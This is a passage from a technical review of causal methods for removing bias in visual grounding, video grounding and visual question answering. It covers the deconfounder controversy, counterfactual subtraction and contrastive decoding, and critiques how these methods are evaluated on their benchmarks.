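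Huang and colleagues argue that longer queries contain more language bias, so RED has more to remove. They point to a gain of 3.16 points on ReferItGame, an older dataset of referring phrases, but only 0.25 on Flickr30K Entities, where many queries are as short as "a man" or "a bench". The form of the layer suggests a simpler explanation, in line with the capacity objection. The layer reweights the words of a query, so it can change little when there are only one or two, whether or not the query is biased. It also helped most in the detector without elaborate attention of its own, as one would expect if the benefit came from better use of the words.

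In one ablation, the auto-encoder received the image along with the query, and the detector scored 68.55% on the RefCOCOg test, keeping 88% of the gain. Applying attention to the image features as well as the words gave 68.11%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first variant does worse because the image features change during training and no longer match the fixed dictionary. Every setting they tried between 5 and 20 clusters clearly beat the baseline. None of these tests replaces the dictionary with random vectors or uses ordinary learned attention over words, so they cannot show whether the gain comes from deconfounding or from better word weighting.

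In the two failure cases shown, RED does not remove the sort of bias it should have removed. In one, the models with and without RED both choose a colourful computer screen, a kind of object that is more common in the data. In the other, both choose the bench in the middle, although a complicated description refers to something else.

### Whether the testB results show deconfounding

The RefCOCO test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a gain in accuracy on them is weak evidence of deconfounding, as with the captioning and emotion results.

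Huang and colleagues reply that RED helps more on testB than on testA or the validation set, and that testB differs more from the training data. The table gives RED's gain in percentage points for three of the models. LBYL is a stronger one-stage model that divides the image into parts around each position.

| Model | RefCOCO val | RefCOCO testA | RefCOCO testB | RefCOCO+ val | RefCOCO+ testA | RefCOCO+ testB |
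|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector | 4.09 | 4.77 | 5.43 | 6.64 | 5.76 | 6.58 |
| MCN, frozen BERT | 0.30 | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 2.70 |
| LBYL | 1.30 | 0.29 | 3.51 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 2.71 |

The gain is largest on testB in five of the six comparisons, but all three models also make the most errors there, which leaves more room for improvement. RED removes 19% of the simple detector's errors on RefCOCO testB and 20% on testA. On RefCOCO+, it removes 13% on testB and 15% on testA. For LBYL on RefCOCO, the share of errors removed is still largest on testB, at 14%, compared with 6% on validation and 2% on testA.

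The LBYL result is the best evidence for the reply, but it is indirect. TestB contains different kinds of objects from testA, but its images weren't chosen to show objects in unusual positions. A direct test would compare objects in typical and unusual positions and check whether RED improves accuracy mainly on the unusual ones.

### Grounding in video

In video grounding, a model receives a sentence and finds the start and end of the moment it describes. Nan, Qiao and colleagues (2021) applied back-door adjustment to this task in *Interventional Video Grounding with Dual Contrastive Learning*. In Charades-STA, a dataset of mostly indoor activities, they counted 208 training examples related to holding a vacuum cleaner and 35 related to fixing one. A model trained on this data tends to match "a person fixes a vacuum" to a moment when someone is holding one.

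RED's clusters have no names, whereas Nan and colleagues specify what their confounder contains. Most captions say that somebody does something, so they use a vocabulary of roles, actions and objects. A language-processing program extracts these phrases from the captions, and each phrase z gets a weight p(z) equal to its share of the occurrences in its part of the vocabulary. A learned layer turns the phrase into a vector, which the model adds to the combined features X of the video and query:

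P(start, end | do(X)) ≈ P(start, end | Σ_z (X + z) p(z))

Unlike RED, this version uses frequencies and gives the predictor information from the dictionary. But because the weights sum to one, the expression in brackets equals X plus the average phrase vector, and that average is a constant, as in the simplest image layers.

The reported gains are large for such a small change. On Charades-STA, adding the causal module to the base model raised the share of queries with an overlap of at least 0.5 from 41.0% to 48.8%. Contrastive training, which teaches the model to match a query with the frames inside its moment, reached 47.6% without the causal module, and the two together reached 50.2%. The complete model scored 48.6% when only object phrases were used as the confounder. Nan and colleagues credit the difference to roles and actions. But a constant vector cannot tell one activity from another,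 so it is unclear from the formula how the larger vocabulary would help.

Charades-STA is a weak test of deconfounding for the same reason as the RefCOCO datasets. *Can Shuffling Video Benefit Temporal Bias Problem* (2022) notes that target moments occupy similar positions in the dataset's training and test videos, so a model that learns those positions can do well on both. A model may not even need the query, since *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding* (2022) masked every word of it and found that existing models could still exploit the typical content and timing of target moments.

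Video researchers have built the kind of test that the RefCOCO datasets lack. *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) introduced Charades-CD, which redivides the data so that the training set and one of the test sets have similar vocabulary, but moments described with a given verb, such as "cook", occur at different times in each. Learning when cooking usually happens in the training set therefore doesn't help a model on that test set.

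Changing the training data can help on such a test. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) varies the positions of moments in the training videos. With three existing models, this raised the share of queries with an overlap of at least 0.5 from 38.2% to 47.6%, from 35.9% to 39.9%, and from 46.7% to 54.9%. Relying less on the spurious correlation should raise accuracy on this test, so these gains are better evidence that a model relies less on it than gains on the original division of the data.

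*Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (2025) treats entities in the text, such as "baby" and "woman", as observable confounders and uses back-door adjustment for them. It uses front-door adjustment for visual confounders, which are harder to list.

### Grounding in 2025 and 2026

General multimodal models have overtaken the grounding systems that RED was meant to improve. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open general-purpose model, scored 89.6% on the RefCOCOg test, 20 points above the simple detector with RED. The same model still scored higher on RefCOCO+ testA (91.3%) than on testB (82.9%).

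In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can do on these tests without the phrase. They replaced every phrase with "the one" and asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an earlier model in the same family, for a box. It was right 35% of the time on RefCOCO, 39% on RefCOCO+ and 38% on RefCOCOg. Some of this success may come from the model having learned which objects people tend to describe, but some doesn't require that, because an image with a single prominent object has few other plausible answers.

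Scrambling the word order of the phrases lowered the model's accuracy on RefCOCOg from 89.9% to 75.3%, so it could often find the target without using word order. Removing one descriptive detail lowered accuracy only to 85.3%. Many phrases contain more detail than necessary, and a model can ignore part of such a phrase without being penalised.

The Ref-Adv benchmark is designed to prevent these shortcuts. Each image contains at least two other objects of the target's category, including one that fits part of the description, and the phrase gives only enough detail to identify the target. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 21% when the phrase was replaced with "the one" and 58% with the real phrases, compared with about 90% on the older datasets. The drop from the older datasets reflects more than shortcut use, because the new phrases are also longer and more than a fifth of them contain a negation.

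Later models do better on Ref-Adv but still score well below their results on the older datasets. The largest Qwen3.5 model reached 68.0% on the public part of the benchmark. *FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, 2026) combined three models from different developers by choosing the region most of them agreed on, and reached 69.8%. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.47 across families and 0.63 within a family. Agreement between different developers' models is therefore useful evidence, but it cannot reveal a bias that all of them learned.

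Another way to expose a shortcut is to describe an object that is not in the image. In *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), about a fifth of the descriptions contain a subtle error, so that no object matches. Most of the 25 models tested scored 0% on these cases when they answered without an explicit reasoning step. Fine-tuning one model on data that included unmatched descriptions raised its score from 0% to 27.9%. Much of the problem may therefore come from selecting training data so that every phrase has a target. Adjusting for position would not address this kind of selection.

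A model can also get the final box right after making errors at earlier steps. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits complex descriptions into steps and tests whether models can locate the objects at each one. In one group of tasks, each step uses an object found earlier to identify the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol located the final target in 37.8% of these sequences but got every step right in only 24.0%. So in at least 13.8% of the sequences, it found the target after missing an earlier object. It may have used some other clue, although a slightly misplaced box at an earlier step would also count as a miss.

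Some recent work tries to remove language bias without a causal graph. In *BARE*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) learn one set of bias vectors for all phrases and subtract it from the word features, using a learned gate to control how much is subtracted from each word. They intend the vectors to capture biases tied to frequent wording such as "a man in". However, nothing in the training objective requires the vectors to represent bias, so the model could use them for anything else that lowers its error.

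Shuffling the inputs is a more direct check. *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) warns that learned positions alone can produce acceptable bounding boxes, and shuffles images and phrases to see whether a model uses both. A model that fails when given the wrong phrase must be using the words. However, it could still be associating the word "sheep" with the middle of the frame, and only images with sheep elsewhere would reveal this.

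## Can an unobserved confounder be inferred from the data?

RED's substitute confounder comes from a statistical method called the deconfounder. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, introduce it with the question of how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Their data cover 901 actors and 2,828 films. Genre, director and membership of a series all affect both the cast and the revenue, and an analyst can never be sure of having recorded every such confounder. The deconfounder tries to infer the missing ones from the casts alone:

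1. There are many possible causes A₁, …, A_m of one outcome Y. Here A_j records whether actor j is in the film.
2. A confounder that affects several causes makes them dependent. Action films draw on the same pool of actors, so these actors appear together more often than chance would predict.
3. A factor model, which explains many variables by a few hidden ones, finds a variable Z that accounts for this dependence. Given Z, the causes are independent of one another: P(a₁, …, a_m | z) = Π_j P(a_j | z).
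4. Z must then capture every confounder that affects two or more causes. If it missed one, U, the path A₁ ← U → A₂ would stay open, and A₁ and A₂ would still be dependent given Z.
5. If no unobserved confounder affects only one cause, adjusting for Z removes all the confounding.

Wang and Blei test part of this by hiding some of the causes and checking whether the factor model predicts them plausibly. Three of their four models of film casts passed this check. The deconfounder also predicted revenue better than an ordinary regression did for held-out non-English films and slightly worse for a random sample of films, as expected of a method that removes a spurious correlation.

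The conclusion, however, concerns a quantity that the factor model never uses. The potential outcome Y(a) is the revenue a film would have had with cast a, whatever cast it really had. Adjusting for Z works if the causes, taken together, are independent of the potential outcome given Z:

(A₁, …, A_m) ⊥ Y(a) | Z

### The exclusive-or counterexample

Making the causes independent of one another does not make them jointly independent of the potential outcome. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen raised this objection in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) and gave a simple example in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Let the causes A₁ and A₂ be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the potential outcome W be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A₁ and A₂ are independent of each other,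 but together they determine W.

| A₁ | A₂ | W | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

W equals 1 in half of all cases, and this proportion stays the same given the value of A₁ alone or A₂ alone. Each pair of variables is therefore independent, but A₁ and A₂ together determine W and so share one bit of information with it.

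Let Z be a third fair coin, independent of everything else. A₁ and A₂ are independent given Z, so Z passes the factor model's test. But the two causes still determine W given Z.

The resulting error can make a cause with no effect appear to determine Y. Suppose that neither A₁ nor A₂ affects Y, which always equals W. Adjusting for Z gives a probability of 0 that Y is 1 when both causes are 0, and a probability of 1 when only A₂ is 1. The true probability is one half under either intervention.

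Two hidden coins could produce these data. One sets A₁, the other sets A₂, and the outcome is 1 when the coins differ. Each coin affects only one cause, so the fifth step seems to exclude this example. But Wang and Blei's formal condition required only that each cause separately be independent of the potential outcome, and the example meets that condition. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, point out that several single-cause confounders can be combined into one variable that affects many causes. Distinguishing single-cause confounders from multi-cause ones therefore requires knowledge of the causal graph.

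The two hidden coins can be treated as one variable with four values, which affects both causes but leaves them independent. The fourth step does not account for this case because it relies on the assumption that an open path always produces dependence. This assumption is a form of faithfulness, the condition that variables are independent only when the graph implies it.

The exact balance in the example is unusual, because with unfair coins each cause would be correlated with W, but the general objection does not depend on that balance. Ogburn and colleagues argue that any distribution of observed data is compatible with no remaining confounding, so no test of the observed causes can show that Z has removed the confounding.

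### The 2020 reply

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, answer that the counterexamples violate the theory's assumptions, which they restate with a refinement from Imai and Jiang. They define a multi-cause separator as a variable that makes all the causes independent, contains no more information than it needs to do so, and does not completely fix any cause. The theory then requires two things:

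- Some multi-cause separator, together with the recorded covariates, removes all the confounding.
- The causes determine every multi-cause separator through one function, so that Z = f(A). Wang and Blei call this pinpointing.

Pinpointing implies that there is only one separator, so the one that the factor model finds must remove the confounding. In the XOR example, the causes do not pinpoint the coin Z because it is unrelated to them.

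Ogburn and colleagues accepted in an April 2020 update that these assumptions are sufficient, but called the result unsurprising. The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which data on the causes cannot test. In the XOR example, we could replace the coin Z with a constant, which leaves the causes independent and is trivially a function of them, so pinpointing holds. The example then fails only because no separator removes the confounding, and we cannot detect this from the distribution of A₁ and A₂.

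Pinpointing also creates a problem for the back-door formula, which needs the expected outcome E[Y | A = a, Z = z] for every value of z. If Z = f(A), every case with A = a has Z = f(a), so for any other z the formula requires an average over cases that cannot exist, such as Ogburn and colleagues' example E[Y | A = 1, A² = 10]. When Z was only a stand-in for a separate hidden variable, a model of the outcome could fill the gap by extrapolation. Ogburn and colleagues argue that once Z is defined as a function of the causes, there is nothing to extrapolate to. Wang and Blei acknowledge that a pinpointed Z violates positivity (usually called overlap in this literature) for the full set of causes, and say their identification theorems need further technical assumptions for this reason.

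### Measuring the confounder too well or not well enough

If the causes revealed the confounder only roughly, positivity would be less of a problem, but the effect of the causes would not be identifiable without restrictions on the outcome model. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) proves that at least one of these problems arises whenever there is confounding, even if the factor model recovers the joint distribution of the causes and the confounder exactly.

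The sheep example can illustrate both problems. Suppose first that the query reveals the photo type perfectly, because every sheep query comes from a posed photograph. The data still show that 90% of these have a central target, and half of all photographs are posed. The back-door formula becomes

P(central | do(sheep)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + P(central | sheep, candid) × 0.5

No candid photograph has a sheep query, so the last probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

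In the original version, 80% of sheep queries come from posed photographs and 78% have a central target. Suppose a factor model gives the 80% exactly, but nobody knows which photographs are posed. The share of sheep queries that are both posed and central could then be anywhere from 0.58 (0.80 + 0.78 − 1) to 0.78. P(central | do(sheep)) is 0.86 if the share is 0.58 and 0.49 if it is 0.78. This range includes both the correct value, 0.60, and the unadjusted value, 0.78.

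In practice, software still returns a single number. D'Amour simulated six binary causes with 15,000 data points and added a weak penalty of the kind analysts use to stabilise a fit. Changing the penalty's target could move the estimate anywhere in the range. Adding two proxy variables, which depend on the confounder but have no causal link to the causes or the outcome, nearly eliminated the penalty's influence. Standard error bars measure uncertainty within the chosen model, so, as D'Amour (2019) notes in *Comment*, they can shrink around one value while the data remain compatible with many others.

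Some narrower questions can still be answered. If the causes determine Z, we can compare two settings of the causes that give the same Z, because the confounder is the same in both. Wang and Blei give the example of a James Bond film, where Z is assumed to capture genre. The method could estimate the film's revenue with the cast of the Bourne films, which are also spy films, but not with the cast of *The Shawshank Redemption*. It can also estimate the effect of a few causes if the other causes are enough to determine Z and the few still vary for each value of Z.

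### Later work on the deconfounder

If Z is a function of the causes, adding it to a regression that includes all the causes provides no new information. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) shows that under the deconfounder's own assumptions, an ordinary regression on the causes also converges to the correct effects as the number of causes grows. This requires each confounder to affect more and more causes, strongly enough that its total influence on them grows without limit.

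Their formula for the error shows why. Suppose one confounder affects m causes and the outcome, and every coefficient and variance equals 1. The regression then overstates the effect of each cause by 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for a single cause and 0.01 for 99 causes. With 99 causes, each estimate is nearly right, but the estimated effect of raising all of them by one unit is too high by 0.99 because the errors add up. Having many causes therefore improves the estimated effect of changing one cause, but not of changing all of them together.

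Grimmer and colleagues also repeated the six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers and found that neither method reliably beat the other. On the film data, both methods implied that the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who appears in Marvel films for 200 seconds in total, increased a film's revenue more than eightfold and contributed a total of $15.5 billion. Adjusting for the film's budget gave far more reasonable estimates. Budget is a typical shared confounder, which the factor model should have captured from the casts.

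Genetics is a more favourable case because a person's ancestry affects thousands of genetic variants and can also be related to the trait under study. Ogburn and colleagues accept that factor models can work when the causes and the outcome share this kind of structure. Even then, *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (2021) notes that positivity fails if the confounder is a function of the variants, so estimating the effect of setting all of them requires further assumptions.

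Later papers have mostly narrowed the claim or added assumptions. In *Substitute adjustment via recovery of latent variables*, Adams and Hansen (2024) show that the procedure can estimate regression coefficients adjusted for the hidden variable if the regressors are independent given that variable. They treat whether these coefficients are causal effects as a separate question. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) offers two strategies that place no parametric restrictions on the outcome model. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) designs a factor model to avoid losing more overlap than necessary.

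Papers still describe the method differently. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) says it makes causal effects identifiable again, while *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) says such methods generally do not guarantee identification without parametric assumptions. The mathematical question is largely settled, since both sides accept that a good factor model of the causes is not enough by itself to identify the effects. Each application still needs its own argument that the extra assumptions are plausible.

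### Consequences for RED

RED treats the features of a query as the causes, the target's location as the outcome and the auto-encoder's 64-number code as Z. Huang and colleagues justify this setup by repeating Wang and Blei's open-path argument, but in their conclusion they cite D'Amour and call recovering an unobserved confounder "ill-posed in general". The more specific problems below are inferences from RED's equations, not published findings.

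The auto-encoder is deterministic, so each query has exactly one code, which belongs to one cluster. RED nevertheless averages over ten cluster centres for every query, nine of which stand for codes that never occur with that query. The back-door formula needs a prediction for the query combined with each of the ten centres, but the data can inform at most one of these predictions.

The code also need not make the query's features independent. Huang and colleagues assume it does, but they train the auto-encoder only to reconstruct its input. Suppose two features vary a lot and share one cause, while two others vary less and share another. A code that holds a single number will reconstruct the input best by recording the first cause, which leaves the second pair dependent. Perfect reconstruction would not help, because the code would then determine every feature, which Wang and Blei's definition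 of a separator rules out. Wang and Blei also test their factor model on held-out causes before using it, whereas RED's published algorithm goes straight from training the auto-encoder to clustering.

Even a proper factor model might find the wrong variable. The deconfounder requires that the causes do not affect one another, but in a phrase the choice of one word constrains the next. BERT also computes each word's vector from the whole phrase, so the features would be dependent even if photographers had no habits. The most obvious common cause of the words is the object the annotator was looking at. A variable that made the words independent would probably describe that object, perhaps including its position, so adjusting for it would mean adjusting for part of the answer.

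Only one part of RED's justification holds up, namely that a hidden habit can leave traces in several words at once. If sheep, meadows and "facing the camera" tend to occur together in queries about posed photographs, a cluster of such queries is a rough proxy for the photo type and can be found without labels. If the code captured the confounder, the theory would also support comparing different phrases with the same code, because a change in the target's location between them could not be due to the confounder. Few different phrases will share all 64 numbers in the code, so in practice the comparison would have to be between phrases in the same cluster, where the confounder is only roughly constant. RED doesn't make this comparison, and neither the proxy nor the comparison supports averaging over clusters to which the query does not belong.

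## Subtracting what a model would predict from the bias alone

Designers use dictionary layers and substitute confounders to stop a network from learning a bias. Other methods let the network learn the bias, use a counterfactual to estimate how much the bias contributes to each prediction, and subtract that amount at test time.

Suppose a model receives a photograph of green bananas with the question "What color are the bananas?" and answers "yellow". The counterfactual question is what the model would have answered in this case if it had received the same text but no image. An intervention on a population would instead remove the image from every case in a test set and record how often each answer occurs. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) places counterfactual questions on a third level of causal reasoning, above association and intervention.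 A trained network usually gives the same scores every time it processes the same input, so there is no noise to infer and we can answer the counterfactual question by running the network again without the image.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let an input X affect an outcome Y both directly and through a mediator M. Write M(x) for the value of M when X = x, and Y(x, m) for the value of Y when X = x and M = m. With x* as a reference value, such as "no treatment", the effects of changing X from x* to x are:

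Total effect: TE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Total indirect effect: TIE = TE − NDE = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*))

The natural direct effect changes X but holds the mediator at the value it would have had under x*, so the change reaches Y only through the direct arrow from X. Subtracting this effect from the total effect leaves the total indirect effect. No experiment on a patient can measure Y(x, M(x*)) directly, because the patient would have to take a drug and not take it at the same time. In a network, a programmer can compute it by sending x along the direct path and x* to the mediator.

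### Counterfactual VQA

*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applies this decomposition to visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image by choosing from a fixed list. On an early dataset, answering "tennis" to questions about sport was right about 40% of the time. In the paper's causal graph, the question and the image each affect the answer both directly and through a mediator K, which combines information from the two. Niu and colleagues define language bias as the direct effect of the question on the answer.

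Their method works as follows:

1. Three branches of the network score every possible answer. One receives only the question and gives z_q, one receives only the image and gives z_v, and one receives both and gives z_k.
2. A fusion function h combines the scores. The version with the best results uses h = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Another version, called harmonic, multiplies the three sigmoids before a further transformation.
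3. Training rewards correct predictions from the fused score, the question branch and the image branch separately. The question branch therefore learns the typical answers to each kind of question.
4. At test time, the model computes the fused score again with a constant c in place of z_v and z_k. It subtracts the second score from the first and chooses the answer with the largest difference:

TIE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

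The constant is the same for every answer and stands for a blind guess. Niu and colleagues learn its value by making the question-only prediction about as confident as the full one.

The table below is a worked example of the banana question, with invented scores and c = 0. "Table" is a possible answer because the photograph shows a table.

| Answer | z_q | z_v + z_k | Full score | Question-only score | Difference |
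|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 3 | 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| Green | 1 | 2 | −0.05 | −0.31 | 0.26 |
| Table | −4 | −1 | −5.01 | −4.02 | −0.99 |

"Yellow" has the highest full score, but "green" wins after the subtraction.

The subtraction can also reverse the bias. If the image supported yellow and green equally, with a score of 2 each, green would still win by 0.26 to 0.04. When two answers have equal image support above the blank level, the formula always gives the larger difference to the one with the lower question score. Niu and colleagues want to keep useful language context, such as that a question about colour needs a colour as its answer. But if the image branches gave "table" a score of 0.5, its difference would be 0.49 and it would beat "green", so the combined branch has to rule out such answers.

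Two earlier methods, RUBi and Learned-Mixin, also train a question-only branch but discard it at test time. Using the subtraction in RUBi instead of discarding the branch raised accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7% on VQA-CP v2, the main test of the subtraction method.

### What VQA-CP rewards

VQA-CP v2 redivides the VQA v2 dataset so that the typical answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Each question belongs to one of 65 types, based on its opening words. Questions with the same type and answer form a group, and each group goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. A model that memorises the usual answer to each type of question should therefore do badly on the test.

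The first three rows below show Niu and colleagues' results with an existing network, S-MRL. The last row comes from *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), in which Teney, Kafle and colleagues guessed at random, drawing each answer with a probability inversely related to its frequency in training.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
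| Extra branches in training, dropped at test | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| Question-only score subtracted | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |

Inverted guessing does well on yes/no questions without using the image because the usual answer to a type of question in training is usually wrong in the test. Teney and colleagues also took an ordinary model and always rejected its first choice, which raised its yes/no accuracy from 43% to 82%. The 91% from subtraction is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the image more.

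A model that had merely stopped using the bias should do about equally well on the test set and on held-out questions that resemble the training data. The best subtraction model scored 91% on yes/no questions in the test set but only 66% on held-out ones, which suggests that it partly inverts the bias. The harmonic version, built on another network called UpDn, does not show this pattern, with 75% on yes/no questions in the test set and 79% on held-out ones. Its overall held-out accuracy was 65.5%, close to the 64.7% that Teney and colleagues measured for an ordinary model of similar design. Its overall test accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 39.7% for the original UpDn. These results are better evidence of a real improvement, although the improvement is smaller than the headline result.

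Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the "other" questions, which are harder to answer by guessing. The harmonic UpDn model scored 45.2% on these, above the 41.7% Niu and colleagues got when they retrained UpDn but below UpDn's published result of 46.1%. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that researchers had used the test set to choose settings for almost all methods.

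### Keeping the context of a scene

The subtracted run can also keep part of the image. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) studies models that list the relations between objects in an image, such as "dog standing on surfboard". Annotators use vague relations such as "on" and "near" much more often than specific ones, so models tend to predict the vague ones.

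In these models, the visual features x of two objects affect the predicted relation directly and through the objects' classes z. Tang and colleagues replace the features with their average x̄ over the training set, but keep the classes and the surrounding image region:

TDE = Y(x, z) − Y(x̄, z)

This difference is the total direct effect, which holds the mediator at its actual value. The subtracted score reflects the relation the model would predict for some dog and some surfboard in this setting. The remaining score comes from visible details, such as the dog's straight legs.

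The subtraction raised the mean recall of an existing model, MOTIFS, from 15.8% to 29.1% when the model received the correct boxes and classes. Mean recall is the share of annotated relations that appear among a model's top 100 predictions, calculated for each relation type and then averaged, so rare relations count as much as common ones. Ordinary recall fell, which Tang and colleagues attribute mostly to more specific predictions, such as "standing on" where the annotator wrote "on".

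A shift towards rare relations could be enough to raise mean recall, much as inversion raises scores on VQA-CP. Subtraction also raised recall on combinations of objects and relations that never occur in training, a stricter test, from 14.5% to 18.2%. Giving rare relations more weight during training raised mean recall to 21.9% but reduced recall on the new combinations to 0.9%. When the model had to predict the object classes itself, recall on new combinations was 3.0% without subtraction and 4.5% with it. With subtraction, it fell to 2.0% if the subtracted run did not keep the predicted classes, so keeping that context helps.

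### The network's graph and the blank input

Both methods compute counterfactuals in a causal graph of the network, not of the world. Counterfactual VQA has a direct arrow from question to answer because it adds a question-only branch to the network. The combined branch also receives the question and could learn that bananas are usually yellow. If it does, that part of the bias passes through the mediator and remains after the subtraction. Training lets the question-only branch learn the bias but does not prevent the combined branch from learning it too.

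The result also depends on what replaces the missing input. Niu and colleagues' best S-MRL model reached 55.1% accuracy using the same constant for every answer. Constants that followed the answer frequencies in the training data gave 38.1%, and constants learned freely for each answer gave 27.5%, both below the original network's 38.5%. The causal graph does not determine which of these represents "no image". If designers blank the actual input instead, the network may receive an input unlike any in its training data, and its response might not reveal the bias it applies to ordinary images.

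### Subtraction in multimodal language models

Researchers now use a similar subtraction to reduce mentions of absent objects by language models that accept images. *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework* (2026) connects Counterfactual VQA with visual contrastive decoding, which needs no extra training. For each new word y, the model runs once with the image v and once with a noisy version v*. With q for the question and the words already written, the new score is

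(1 + α) z(y | v, q) − α z(y | v*, q)

where α sets the strength of the subtraction. In terms of probabilities, this is proportional to

P(y | v, q) × [P(y | v, q) / P(y | v*, q)]^α

The ratio is large for words that the clear image makes more likely. *MAD* (2026) explains that a word that comes from language habits should get a similar score with or without a clear image. Other versions use a clear image in both runs. In the second, instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the image parts that seem least informative.

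This subtraction can also remove useful knowledge. Suppose the bananas are yellow but the photograph is dark. The model gives yellow a probability of 0.95 with the noisy image and 0.80 with the original, and green gets the rest. With α = 1, the new weights are 0.80² / 0.95 = 0.67 for yellow and 0.20² / 0.05 = 0.80 for green. After normalization, green has a probability of 54%, so the subtraction has replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) tries to avoid such errors by subtracting the language-based prediction only when it conflicts with the image-based one, and adding it when they agree.

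Most implementations also exclude words whose original probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Here, this plausibility constraint would preserve the correct answer only if the fraction were above one quarter.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) examines why contrastive decoding improves results on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the correct answers are "yes". The table gives accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5 7B on two parts of the benchmark.

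| Method | COCO accuracy | COCO "yes" | GQA accuracy | GQA "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 87.1 | 39.2 | 80.9 | 54.0 |
| Noisy image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 71.5 | 41.3 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

The noisy image makes the model answer "no" more often, although it is supposed to make the model report objects that aren't there. Subtracting the scores the model gives with the noisy image therefore pushes answers towards "yes". This improves results on the COCO questions, where the model said "yes" too rarely, but worsens them on the GQA questions, where it said "yes" too often. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains on POPE just by telling the model to answer "yes" if possible.

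The plausibility constraint can also improve results without any subtraction. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%, so sampling an answer would be wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "yes" from the options, so the model always answers correctly.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the subtraction separates false "yes" answers from true ones. They ranked answers by how strongly the subtraction pushed them away from "yes". For visual contrastive decoding, a false "yes" ranked above a true one 52.3% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Self-introspective decoding reached 69.1%, but on average it still pushed false answers towards "yes", though less than it pushed true ones. In captioning, always choosing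 the most likely word accounted for most of the reported improvement. Replacing the subtracted difference with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

These results are strong evidence against the usual explanation of why these three methods work. They do not rule out every use of a second run, but a convincing test would need controls like these. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) also reports that the methods require two runs of the model for each new word and fail to keep long answers tied to the image.

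### Training on edited examples

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead of subtracting scores. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change the correct label of texts with as few edits as possible. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, changing "the children are eating" to "the children are drinking" can turn an implied hypothesis into a contradiction. Counterfactual invariance, by contrast, requires the prediction to stay the same when irrelevant attributes change.

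Training on edited examples can weaken a shortcut. A model that received only the hypotheses scored 69% on ordinary test data, which shows that their wording reveals much about the label. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained it on original and edited examples together, it scored only 44%. A model given both sentences scored 67.1% on edited test examples after training on 8,300 original and edited examples, compared with 64.3% after training on 500,000 ordinary examples. On the original test data, however, the model trained on the larger ordinary set scored higher, at 90.4% compared with 73.5%.

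These edited test examples came from the same process as the edited training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that, on test data from other sources, training on edited examples helped no more than training on a similar number of ordinary ones.

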